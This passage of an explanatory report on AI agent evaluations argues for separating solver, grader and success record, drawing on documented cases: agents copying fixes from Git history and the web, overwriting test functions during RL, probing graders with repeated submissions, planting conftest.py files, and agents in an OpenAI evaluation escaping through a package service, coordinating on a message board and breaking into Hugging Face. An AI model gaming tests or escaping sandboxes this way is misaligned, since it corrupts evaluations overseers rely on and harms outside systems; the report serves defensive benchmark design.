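# Separating the solver, evaluator, verifier and success record in AI agent evaluations

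## The roles in an agent evaluation and the permissions each needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent evaluation measures how well it does this. The agent works on a task, then a program judges the result and records a pass or a failure. A benchmark is a set of such tasks with a common scoring method. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use benchmark scores to track progress and companies use them to choose which model to deploy.

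Grading an agent is harder than marking a written exam because the agent can interfere with the grading. It sometimes works on the same computer that holds the tests, and its code usually has to run before anyone can judge it. An agent with too much access can read the expected answers, change the tests or write the result itself, and its score then reflects its control over the scoring rather than its work on the task. The remedy is to divide the evaluation into roles and give each role only the access it needs.

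### One task from instruction to score

In one task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs in software repositories, the agent has to extend how ABS, a small scripting language, slices strings and lists. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` should then take every second letter and return `"ace"`, and a step of −1 should reverse a list.

The *harness* is the software that launches the agent and later collects the score. It starts a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs) that holds the source code of the ABS interpreter, then passes the instruction to the agent. The agent is the *solver*, a term that also covers any code the agent writes, because that code can still run after the agent has stopped. The solver edits the interpreter, builds it and tries a few expressions. When it has finished, the harness gathers the changed files, which are the *candidate*.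 The candidate passes to grading through a declared channel called the *handoff*.

The *evaluator* runs the candidate on test inputs. It builds the modified interpreter, feeds it the expressions and records the output, perhaps `"ace"` or an error message, as an *observation*, without judging it. The *verifier* compares the observation with the acceptance conditions and decides pass or fail. It needs the expected answers, which are part of the *hidden data*, along with any test inputs that the solver must not see. The *success state* is the stored record of a pass, which may be a reward file, an exit code, a database row or a status field, depending on the system. The harness reads it, adds it to the results of the other tasks and reports a percentage.

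Few benchmarks keep the evaluator and the verifier this far apart. In the original ABS task, a single test runs the expression and checks the answer, and Houlamy and colleagues had to split that test in two for their framework, SplitBench. A component that does both jobs is a *grader*, though its name varies between systems. Harbor, the task framework that DeepSWE uses, has a "verifier" that also runs the tests, so it is a grader. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes an "evaluator" that is also a grader, because it both recomputes an engineering result and issues the score.

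### Who may read and write what

Houlamy and colleagues sort the materials for the ABS task into three classes: public materials, which the agent can see; evaluation inputs, which only the environment that runs the tests receives; and hidden materials, which never leave the trusted side. Extending this scheme to cover write access gives the following minimum permissions for a coding task.

| Item | May read | May write | What a solver could do with too much access |
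|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | All roles | Benchmark author | Make the task easier |
| Workspace | Solver; harness, when it collects the candidate | Solver | Leave files behind that alter the grading, if grading happens there |
| Tests and their inputs | Evaluator; the solver's code gets each input when it runs | Benchmark author | Replace a test with one that accepts anything |
| Expected answers | Verifier | Benchmark author | Copy them into the candidate |
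| Observations | Verifier, benchmark operator | Evaluator | Report outputs that never occurred |
| Success state | Harness, benchmark operator | Verifier | Record a pass outright |

Two rows need qualification. The solver's code does receive test inputs, though only when it is about to evaluate them, because an interpreter cannot evaluate an expression without receiving it. The evaluator writes the observation, but the contents come from the solver's code, so a careful verifier treats the observation as a claim that still needs checking.

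As the read column shows, the solver cannot read observations or verdicts either, because it could use them to decide when to retry. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time, and can try again whenever it learns that it failed, passes within three independent tries about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). This roughly doubles its score without any cheating. For this reason, the harness in Trashchenkov's benchmark repeats a run after a dropped connection or a similar fault, but never after a poor answer. A benchmark can allow several attempts as long as it reports the result as a several-attempt score.

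A solver can still check its own work, and a good one will. In the ABS task, the agent can run the interpreter on as many expressions as it likes, and may well find its bugs that way. Houlamy and colleagues write that these runs "do not count toward the verdict". They would wrongly count if, say, the grader ran test files that the solver last edited, or accepted a log that the solver's code printed. One way to test for this is to imagine that the solver's own checks had all given the opposite result while the candidate stayed the same. If the verdict would change, the solver is grading itself. Trashchenkov applies the same rule to the agent's written explanation, which his benchmark stores to help diagnose errors but leaves out of the score, so a fluent defence of a physically impossible plan earns no credit.

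### What a merged score means

Suppose an agent honestly solves a share *q* of its tasks, and a fault in the permissions lets it turn an unsolved attempt into a pass with probability *h*. The benchmark reports

*q* + (1 − *q*)*h*.

With *q* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.5, the reported rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. This agent ranks above an honest one that scores 0.60, though it can solve only half as many tasks.

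A reader can't recover *q* and *h* from the 0.65 alone. An agent with *q* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3 gets the same score, and so does an honest agent that solves 65% of the tasks. A uniform correction doesn't help either, because ranks go wrong when *h* differs between agents. The failure rate is (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*), so if *h* were equal for all agents, and below 1, their order would stay the same and only the gaps between them would shrink. When *h* reaches 1, the score is 1 whatever *q* is, so it can't be used to rank agents. This is plausible, since according to Houlamy and colleagues, an automated auditor called BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

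*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, measured how much agents cheat when nobody has built them to. The researchers gave 22 models 23 challenges from Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag puzzles in which the solver must exploit a weakness to obtain a secret string, the flag. The harness checked each flag from outside the sandbox, so the risk came from read access rather than forged verdicts. The models could search the web, where solutions to these old contest puzzles are easy to find, and could look through files in their own sandbox. A language model audited every transcript for cheating, a pattern search flagged what it might have missed, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disputes.

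With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Putting the 41.5% and 26.1% averages into the formula gives an *h* of about 0.21.

That estimate is probably too high, because the share of clean solves rose to 36.0% when the researchers told the models not to cheat. Some of the cheating had therefore replaced work the models could have done, and the 41.5% overstated their ability by closer to 6 points than 15. In the most extreme case, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks at first, 11 of them by cheating, and then solved 20 cleanly once told not to cheat. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and prompt only once and warn against reading anything into differences of four tasks or fewer for a single model, but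 Opus 4.8's increase from 8 clean solves to 20 is well above that threshold.

Removing cheated passes from a score afterwards takes away credit the solver did not earn, but it cannot show what the solver would have done without access to the answers. At first, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each passed 19 tasks, but GPT-5.5 solved 15 of them cleanly, far more than Opus 4.8. Under the instruction, Opus 4.8 had 20 clean solves and GPT-5.5 had 17, so the two were again nearly tied.

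"Cheating" is a harsh word for what the models did in the first condition, where no rule forbade a web search. The word doesn't affect how to treat the score, because a downloaded flag is no evidence of skill at exploiting the weakness. The missing rule does help explain why Kouremetis and colleagues found so much more cheating than two earlier audits they cite, which found it in about 0.3% of Cybench logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Other evaluations may include anti-cheating instructions by default. Kouremetis and colleagues left them out, and also counted failed attempts to cheat and snooping in the sandbox.

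### Telling the agent not to cheat

Forbidding cheating in the prompt is much cheaper than rebuilding an evaluation. The same study tested two prompts that did this. The standard one told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag online or in the task's infrastructure. The severe one added a statement that the evaluation was monitored, a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure.

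| Prompt | Tasks with a cheating attempt | Cheated passes | Clean solve rate | Tasks with web cheating | Tasks with infrastructure probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% | 161 | 15 |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% | 76 | 29 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% | 25 | 20 |

The researchers audited 1,518 attempts and analysed 1,495 of them. They left out one model's run under the standard prompt because the model had mostly quit without trying.

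The objection has considerable merit. Cheating fell by about three quarters and honest work increased. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that nobody can pass without cheating. Stricter instructions cut the cheating rate there from over 85% to as low as 1%. An evaluator who leaves out such an instruction misses an easy improvement.

But models differ widely in how far they follow the instruction. Under the severe prompt, the share of tasks on which Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat fell from 65.2% to zero, while Grok 4.20's share fell from 52.2% to 43.5%. Eight models still produced cheated passes under that prompt, and in seven cases across the study's severe runs, a model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Evaluators must audit the transcripts to learn whether their model follows the instruction, so relying on the prompt takes more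 work than just adding it.

Web searches fell steeply under the severe prompt but probing of the sandbox did not, and seven models that had at first left the infrastructure alone began to probe it. The evidence that models changed how they cheat is weaker than the evidence for the overall drop. A change from 15 cases to 20 is small, and probing's share of the cheating would have risen anyway once the heaviest web searchers stopped. Both prompts also mention places where an answer might be, which could have given some models the idea, but the experiment was not designed to test this. Kouremetis (2026), in the blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, counts four models in which the prompt increased cheating. The full paper treats such increases as within the variation expected between runs, which seems the safer reading.

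Trashchenkov answers the objection by arguing that nothing compels an agent to follow a written instruction, so isolation must be "structural rather than instructional". In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between inner protections, which constrain the agent's behaviour, and outer protections, which constrain what its environment permits. They argue that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, which they find especially odd in security evaluations, where the skill being tested is breaking into systems. Outer protections can also fail, since agents may escape from containers, but an evaluator can attack and harden a container before the run and has no comparable way to harden a written instruction.

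An instruction is even less likely to restrain an agent when the score serves as a training reward, because reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. By the formula above, each point added to *h* raises the expected reward by 1 − *q* points, and each point added to *q* raises it by 1 − *h*. For the agent with *q* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.5, those gains are 0.7 and 0.5, so getting better at cheating raises the reward more than getting better at the task. The more the agent cheats, the less reward it gains from improving at the task. *Steering RL Training* describes a small demonstration in which Qwen3-4B was rewarded for solving programming problems but could also overwrite the function that tested its solutions. It learned to do so within about 80 to 100 training steps in every observed run, and did it 79% of the time in evaluation. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*,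 Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to steal an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The starting model never made such attacks. Where no clear grader was present, the trained model appeared to behave well, which makes the damage hard to notice. The researchers chose faulty environments on purpose, so the experiment shows what a careless training run might produce but is weaker evidence of how often real runs have this result.

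### Older rules for the same problem

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out security principles that also apply to agent evaluations. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges its job requires. The permission table above applies this rule to six items. Separation of privilege means that a lock is safer if opening it requires two keys instead of one. In an evaluation, a pass should require both a correct output from the solver and a decision from a verifier that the solver cannot reach. Least common mechanism means avoiding mechanisms that several users share and all depend on, such as a container in which the solver works and the grader later runs its tests.

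Businesses came to a related rule through bookkeeping. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) observed that most discussions of computer security were about preventing disclosure, whereas companies worry mainly about whether their data are correct. *Commercial Security*, a page from Cambridge's computer laboratory, gives the example of a stock list, which someone can check by counting the actual stock. It also describes the safeguard now usually called separation of duty, under which no one may carry out a sensitive sequence of steps alone. The employee who orders goods should not also confirm their delivery and approve the payment. Likewise, a solver that writes the code should not also write the record of its success.

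An agent evaluation needs to keep the expected answers secret and protect the tests, observations and success state from tampering. It can succeed at one and fail at the other. At Dreadnode, the solver could not alter the flag check because it was outside the sandbox, but the answers could be found with a web search.

The closest precedent is the programming contest, where automatic graders have long run code from strangers with a motive to cheat. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) surveys attacks on these graders, drawing on Mareš's time on the technical committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics. Since 2010 the olympiad has linked each contestant's code and a small piece of grading code into one program, so the two share memory. In a simple guessing game, for example, the grading code holds a secret number and limits the contestant to 20 questions. The contestant's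 code can save a copy of the grader's state, ask a question and then restore the old state, so the question count never reaches the limit. In the table's terms, the solver has write access to the evaluator's records.

The organisers tried concealment, giving the grader's internal functions cryptic names and having it write a secret marker at the start of its output, but some contestants still cheated successfully. In a 2021 survey in *Olympiads in Informatics*, the journal of the International Olympiad in Informatics, Mareš calls further patching futile. He recommends instead running untrusted code in a sandbox with a narrow, well-defined interface to the trusted parts. For tasks without interaction, he recommends checking correctness entirely outside the sandbox, after the solution has stopped. Tasks with very frequent exchanges between solution and grader remain difficult, because passing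 messages between separate programs can be too slow.

Mareš also shows that a solver can learn about secret tests from feedback that looks harmless. If the system reports time and memory for each test case, a contestant's program can read a secret input and encode part of it in its running time and memory use. He estimates that each submission can leak 13 bits per test case, 8 through memory and 5 through time. That is too little to copy out a full set of tests but enough to reveal the size of an input. This leak is another reason to keep observations away from the solver.

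Programming contest practice only partly applies to coding agents. As Houlamy and colleagues note, Mareš assumes that a submission is a single program, which the grader compiles and runs, while a coding agent leaves behind an entire modified environment. The evaluation's designers therefore have to decide which of those changes count as the candidate at the handoff. Even a single program could have more access than contest organisers had planned. They restricted the program while it ran but often let the compiler read large parts of the disk. A contestant could make the compiler copy a file into the finished program, which in effect gave the solver access to any file the compiler could read.

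## Keeping the answers where the solver cannot read them

A copied answer is a correct output, so it passes even carefully run tests. The evaluator therefore has to block the solver's access to the answers beforehand. Four routes to the answers recur in the documented cases: files in the solver's environment, the history of a code repository, the open web, and the scores that the grader sends back.

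### Files in the solver's environment

The solver's container doesn't need the expected answers, so the obvious restriction is to leave them out and search the container for stray copies before the run. An answer is harder to protect when the solver needs to use something that contains it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which an agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. The agent could send test inputs to the original and compare the outputs. It found a previously unknown flaw in this testing interface, reached the program behind it and copied that program into its submission. It received a high reward, and training then reinforced the behaviour. If the solver may choose its own inputs, the original must be available during the task, so it should run on a separate machine, behind an interface that lets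 only inputs and outputs through.

A leftover file can also help the agent without containing the answer. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes a task built on a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug but failed, because its container had a version of jq from after the fix. It inferred that a fix already existed and went looking for it. To remove this clue, the benchmark's author has to install software from before the fix.

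### Repository history

Many coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench and relatives such as SWE-bench Pro, take a public repository, return it to its state just before a bug was fixed, and ask the agent to fix that bug. But Git, the program that tracks a project's versions, still stores the later versions after the current files are rolled back. Unless the benchmark's developers delete those versions, the solver can find the fix with an ordinary history search.

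*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, a training run of Laguna M.1 gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The containers still held the full repository history, and the agent had been searching it for the reference solution. A user had reported the same flaw in SWE-bench Pro the year before. Poolside's team also found it in Multi-SWE-bench, in the build files of SWE-PolyBench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual, where other branches had been removed but version tags that could lead to the solution remained.

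Poolside closed the route by deleting all history outside the current branch. The harness at Cursor, where Jain works, deletes the entire history before the agent starts, creates a new one with a single entry, and restores the original only for scoring. Either method works, but fixing the benchmark does not fix copies that people have already downloaded. SWE-bench's maintainers had removed the later history from their own containers, yet Cursor was still using older images.

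### The open web

Even with the Git history removed, the fix is usually still on GitHub, where most of these projects are published. Jain reports that Cursor used an agent to audit the records of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of the audited runs, the agent found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git history.

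Cursor then reran the benchmarks with the history sealed and internet access blocked, except to a list of package registries, the sites from which programmers install published software.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard score (%) | Restricted score (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
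| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 depended on copying less than the 63% figure suggests. If that share applies to the run that scored 87.1%, retrieved fixes account for about 55 of its 87 points, but the restrictions lowered its score by only 14 points. As in Dreadnode's experiment, most of the copying was on tasks the model could have solved itself. If *q* in the earlier formula is the restricted score, *h* is about 0.52 for Opus 4.8 and 0.45 for Composer 2.5. Composer lost more points because it had more unsolved tasks on which copying could help. These values are rough because the restrictions also block legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

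The restrictions also changed the ranking. Among the 18 model settings that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 came ninth under the standard harness and last under the restricted one.

Cursor sells coding tools and has its own model, Composer. It also has a private benchmark, CursorBench, which looks better if public benchmarks look unreliable. But the company published results in which Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and the score comparison does not depend on the auditor's judgement. The prompt does affect the size of the drop. Jain notes that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

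Poolside tried to stop agents from finding answers on the web by blocking only GitHub. This worked fairly well for the SWE-bench family, but the software that set up the agent and ran the tests needed GitHub to install dependencies. Agents also had legitimate reasons to use it, such as reading the source code of a library they were using. Some agents turned instead to web archives, the code host Bitbucket and package registries, though not every attempt succeeded. In early tests, instructing agents not to copy solutions reduced the cheating but did not end it.

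Isolating the grader does not help if the solver can find the answers elsewhere. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examines a run from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which the agent had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. The agent found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format. Its submission passed all ten tests and earned the full reward of 1.00. The task's "verifier", which this report would call a grader, ran in isolation, and the agent never touched it. Another agent on the same task built a matching program from the files it was meant to use and also received 1.00. Nothing in the final file showed which agent had done the work. Preventing this would require removing the labels from the public repository or blocking the solver's access to it.

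### Network allowlists and their limits

A blocklist like Poolside's blocks only the destinations on it, so an agent can look for one that was overlooked. An allowlist, which Cursor's restricted harness uses, blocks every destination that isn't on it, including the overlooked ones. Giving each role its own list would also solve part of Poolside's problem, because the grader could then fetch its dependencies from GitHub while the solver could not.

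The allowed destinations can still hold answers. A package registry, for example, offers releases made after the repair, which contain the fix. Poolside saw agents search registries for such fixes, and Cursor's allowlist admits registries, so Cursor's restricted scores may still include some copying. Jain calls the control "best-effort". A local copy of the registry, frozen at the date of the bug, would exclude the later releases.

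Some tasks need the open web. One in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires the agent to download a YouTube video of someone playing the text adventure *Zork* and extract the moves. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the list of moves instead. Adams and colleagues conclude that leaked solutions will always exist for an agent with network access to find, and that blocking the web would remove a skill they want to measure. Their argument is persuasive for tasks whose solutions are already public, but if a task is new and its answers are unpublished, a web search can find related work but not the answer.

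The boundary between research and copying is also sometimes unclear. On another Terminal-Bench task, which involved path tracing (a way of rendering images), Poolside's agent found a small published renderer that resembled the solution but didn't match it. Programmers often adapt existing solutions, so Adams and colleagues declined to call this cheating outright. An allowlist can't settle such cases, so the benchmark's designers have to state what the solver may consult.

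### A permitted service that led outside

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped a much tighter restriction and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Each task gives the agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to exploit the vulnerability to obtain a flag. OpenAI ran several models on the tasks with some of its usual safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model carried out most of the escape and break-in.

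The agents had no direct internet access, but OpenAI let them install software through Artifactory, a package service that it hosted internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, this was meant to let agents install packages without contacting public registries themselves. Artifactory did have internet access, because it had to download the packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used them to make it forward their requests to other sites. Each agent was contacting only a permitted service, and as Houlamy and colleagues note, a policy that restricts only destinations cannot prevent this.

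OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they all used the same Artifactory, and some began leaving notes there for others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had already rebuilt Artifactory once, after agents took it over and caused an outage in early July. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

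According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research concluded more specifically that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had reconstructed how ExploitGym generates its flags and could compute the flag for any of their tasks. OpenAI says that the benchmark's public code makes this easy.

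The agents doubted that a correct flag would be enough. ExploitGym's paper describes a second condition, that the agent obtained the flag through the intended vulnerability, and the agents expected a model to check this by reading their transcripts. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents therefore looked for a way to make a flag they had computed look as if it came from the intended exploit. They attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

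OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. The second condition had never been implemented, so the computed flags would have passed, and breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised any agent's score.

METR's account of the motive rests on about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and covered events only up to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The two explanations are compatible, since some agents searched for solutions before the larger effort turned to the scorer. METR's explanation fits better because the agents already had the flags.

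Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's developers, said that models had cheated on the benchmark before, but only inside the sandbox and the repositories it provided. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that his team had expected shortcuts and designed a way to detect them. Such detection can protect a score but does not contain the agent.

OpenAI now prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service for workflows that need it. It has put separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider cluster, so that if one fails, the other can still block access to the internet. A simpler option for many benchmarks is to install the packages before the run, or to serve them from a fixed copy with no internet connection. A compromised package server then could not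 forward requests to the internet. The evaluator would have to know in advance which packages a solver might want, and give each run its own copy if the runs are supposed to be independent.

### What a score gives away

The last route to the answers is through the grader's replies, so it stays open even when the network is sealed. *WildRoadBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) limits what those replies reveal. In its agent track, an agent builds a program that finds damage in drone photographs of roads. The grader runs outside the agent's sandbox and holds the test images and labels in its memory. The agent submits its program and receives a single number, the average precision over all types of damage, with no detail about any image or category. It can submit at most five times in five hours.

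A solver can still learn a lot about the answers from a single score if it can request that score often enough. Suppose a test has *n* yes/no questions and the grader returns the exact share of correct answers. The solver submits any set of guesses, then changes only the first guess and resubmits. If the score rises by 1/*n*, the new guess is right, and if it falls by 1/*n*, the old one was. Repeating this for each question reveals every answer in *n* + 1 queries.

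Suppose the answers to four questions are yes, no, no, yes. A solver that guesses "yes" for all four scores 50%. Changing only the first guess to "no" lowers the score to 25%, so the first answer is yes. Changing only the second raises the score to 75%, so that answer is no, and the same happens with the third. The solver doesn't need to test the fourth, because the original 50% means that exactly two answers are yes.

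Agents have done this without anyone suggesting it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe an Anthropic project in which Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weak one. The researchers removed all training and test labels from the agents' sandboxes. The agents sent their predictions to a remote grader and received a score called the performance gap recovered, which Anthropic defines as 0 when the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 when it reaches its best possible performance. If the weak model's accuracy is *w* and the best possible accuracy is *s*, an accuracy of *a* gives a score of

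(*a* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

Rescaling accuracy in this way does not hide the labels, because changing one prediction still moves the score up or down. The agents picked the five test examples they were least sure about, tried both labels for each and kept whichever scored higher. This was efficient because a prediction that is close to a guess is wrong about half the time, while a confident one is probably right, so checking it gains little.

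The agents also exploited the feedback without recovering particular labels. In an extreme case, one agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the version that scored best, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. This favors models that score well on that test set by luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is the data researchers use to tune a method before its real test.

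A more detailed score can reveal the hidden labels in fewer queries. Many data-science contests use log-loss, which penalises contestants according to the probability they gave each correct label. A contestant can choose those probabilities so that, after subtracting a known constant from the score and rescaling it, a correct label of "yes" adds 1 to the total on the first question, 2 on the second and 4 on the third. A total of 5 then means the labels are yes, no, yes, so one query reveals all three.

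Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used a version of this method in a cervical-cancer screening contest on the competition website Kaggle. The task was to sort 512 medical images into three classes. Without training a classifier, Whitehill recovered up to six labels per query and all 512 in fewer than 100 queries. The perfect score tied for first and was listed fourth among 848 contestants. Kaggle allowed only five queries a day, but the contest ran long enough for Whitehill to submit them all.

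### Limiting the leak

A limit on the total number of queries is more effective. With *n* yes/no questions, exact accuracy can take *n* + 1 values, so each reply reveals at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits of information. For 1,000 questions that is just under 10 bits, so five replies can reveal at most about 50 of the 1,000 bits in the answers. Changing one guess at a time would recover only four answers in five queries, and no strategy could guarantee recovering all 1,000 answers in fewer than 101 queries.

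This protection fails if agents pool their queries. Two hundred runs with five submissions each make 1,000 queries. The Anthropic agents had a place to share what they learned by design, and the OpenAI agents had one against OpenAI's intentions. The limit should therefore apply to the combined submissions of all agents that can share information. It may also have to be very low. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the cheating only at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. At any cap they considered practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still cheated.

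Reporting coarser scores gives the answers only limited protection. If the grader rounds accuracy to the nearest whole percentage point, changing one guess in 1,000 usually leaves the reported score the same. But a solver can search for a set of guesses at a rounding boundary, where one fewer correct answer lowers the reported score. Changing any single guess in that set then lowers the score if the guess was right and leaves it unchanged if it was wrong. The search takes about ten extra queries if reversing every guess would change the reported score, as it would for any solver whose accuracy is clearly different from 50%. A pass or fail verdict on the whole test reveals answers in the same way when the solver can get close to the pass mark.

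Random noise has similar limits. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) shows how to recover all the labels even from distorted scores, and *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) extends the result to a wider class of scores. In the second paper's experiment on records of *Titanic* passengers, full recovery took more queries as noise increased but remained possible. The first paper suggests randomly altering some labels before scoring, which leaves an attacker unsure of each recovered label, or scoring a random subset of unknown size. Both defences also make the score less accurate for honest solvers. Whitehill mentions a better-targeted defence, the Ladder mechanism of Blum and Hardt, which releases a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin.

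The most dependable remedy is to compute the official score on data that was not used to score any earlier query. In the second stage of the Kaggle contest, the organisers added new images, which made up 75% of the final test set. Whitehill had no information about these and fell from fourth place to 225th. Such a set protects against lucky seeds as well as stolen labels, but only for the first official result. If developers see that result, change their system and test again, the final set becomes another source of feedback.

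WildRoadBench has no such set, since its official score is the best of the five submissions on the same hidden images. Taking the best of several results favours lucky ones. On a test with 1,000 yes/no questions, the best of five submissions that each had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors would score nearly 52% on average. Submissions from one agent are usually more alike, so the real effect is probably smaller. A larger risk is that Liu and colleagues' grader runs the submitted program inside the process that holds the labels. Houlamy and colleagues cite a METR report of a model retrieving the correct answer from a running scorer's memory.

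### Open benchmarks and hidden answers

Answers are safest when nobody outside the evaluation has seen them, but secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check. Outsiders found many of the faults described here because the benchmarks were public. Poolside could inspect the SWE-bench Pro containers and send a fix to their authors. Zheng and colleagues drew on more than 31,000 public agent runs. Nobody outside Cursor can examine CursorBench in the same way, so readers have to trust a company that is ranking its own product.

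However, once answers are published, an agent may find them on the web, or a model may learn them in training, which restricting network access during the evaluation can't prevent. WildRoadBench is open to both risks. All 1,061 of its images and their labels are released for a separate track that tests vision models, and the same images serve as the hidden test for agents that are allowed to search the web. The best agent scored only 0.168 out of 1, so it presumably didn't find the labels, but a later agent might.

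Most of a benchmark can be public without giving the answers away. Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench so that only the hidden data and a random seed, which the operator chooses for each run, must stay secret. Anyone may read the grading code. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, open design, under which a system's security should depend on a small secret that is easy to change rather than on people not knowing how the system works.

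METR reports that agents in ExploitGym computed a flag from the default seed, and that it matched the flag they later extracted from one target. With a fresh secret seed for each run, they could not have computed the flag from the public code, and other researchers could still have inspected the tasks and run them with their own seeds.

Seeds don't help when the answer is a fixed set of labels or a bug fix that has been on GitHub for years. For labels, benchmark developers can publish a sample of tasks with answers, keep the rest for official scoring, and release the hidden tasks once new ones have replaced them. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden labels at the start, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed them. Old bug fixes can't be hidden, so developers can either restrict web access and report a score for work without it, or allow web access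 and report a score that includes finding existing fixes.

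## Running the tests where the solver cannot change them

A solver that can change the tests can pass without correct answers by making the grader accept whatever it submits. It may be able to do this without editing a test file, because grading also depends on the scoring code, the program that runs the tests, that program's settings and any tools that the test setup calls.

Agents have already tampered with several of these. ImpossibleBench pairs each task with tests that contradict its instructions, so an agent cannot pass honestly. According to Houlamy and colleagues, some agents passed by editing the tests, and others by overloading comparison operators, which leaves the test files intact. In Python, a programmer can define what "equals" means for a new type of object. If a solver's function returns an object that equals everything, a test that checks whether it equals the expected answer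 will pass.

In one attack on a Terminal-Bench task, the agent replaces a utility for downloading files. After the agent has finished, the test setup calls this utility, which installs a modified test runner that reports success regardless of the agent's work. Checking only the test files would not reveal the attack.

### How a patch can pass the tests in SWE-bench

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a nine-line file can make SWE-bench count almost all of its tasks as solved without fixing any bugs.

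SWE-bench does take some precautions. It collects the agent's changes as a patch and applies the patch in a fresh container, so the rest of the agent's environment stays behind. The exploit works within those limits:

1. The patch enters the test container. It may change or add any file in the repository, though most bug fixes need only the source code. This write permission is too wide, and the exploit uses it to add a file called `conftest.py`.
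2. The harness restores the test files. It has a list of the tests that came with the project's real fix, and it returns those files to their official versions. A new file isn't on the list, so it stays. The solver therefore keeps write permission over the settings that control the tests.
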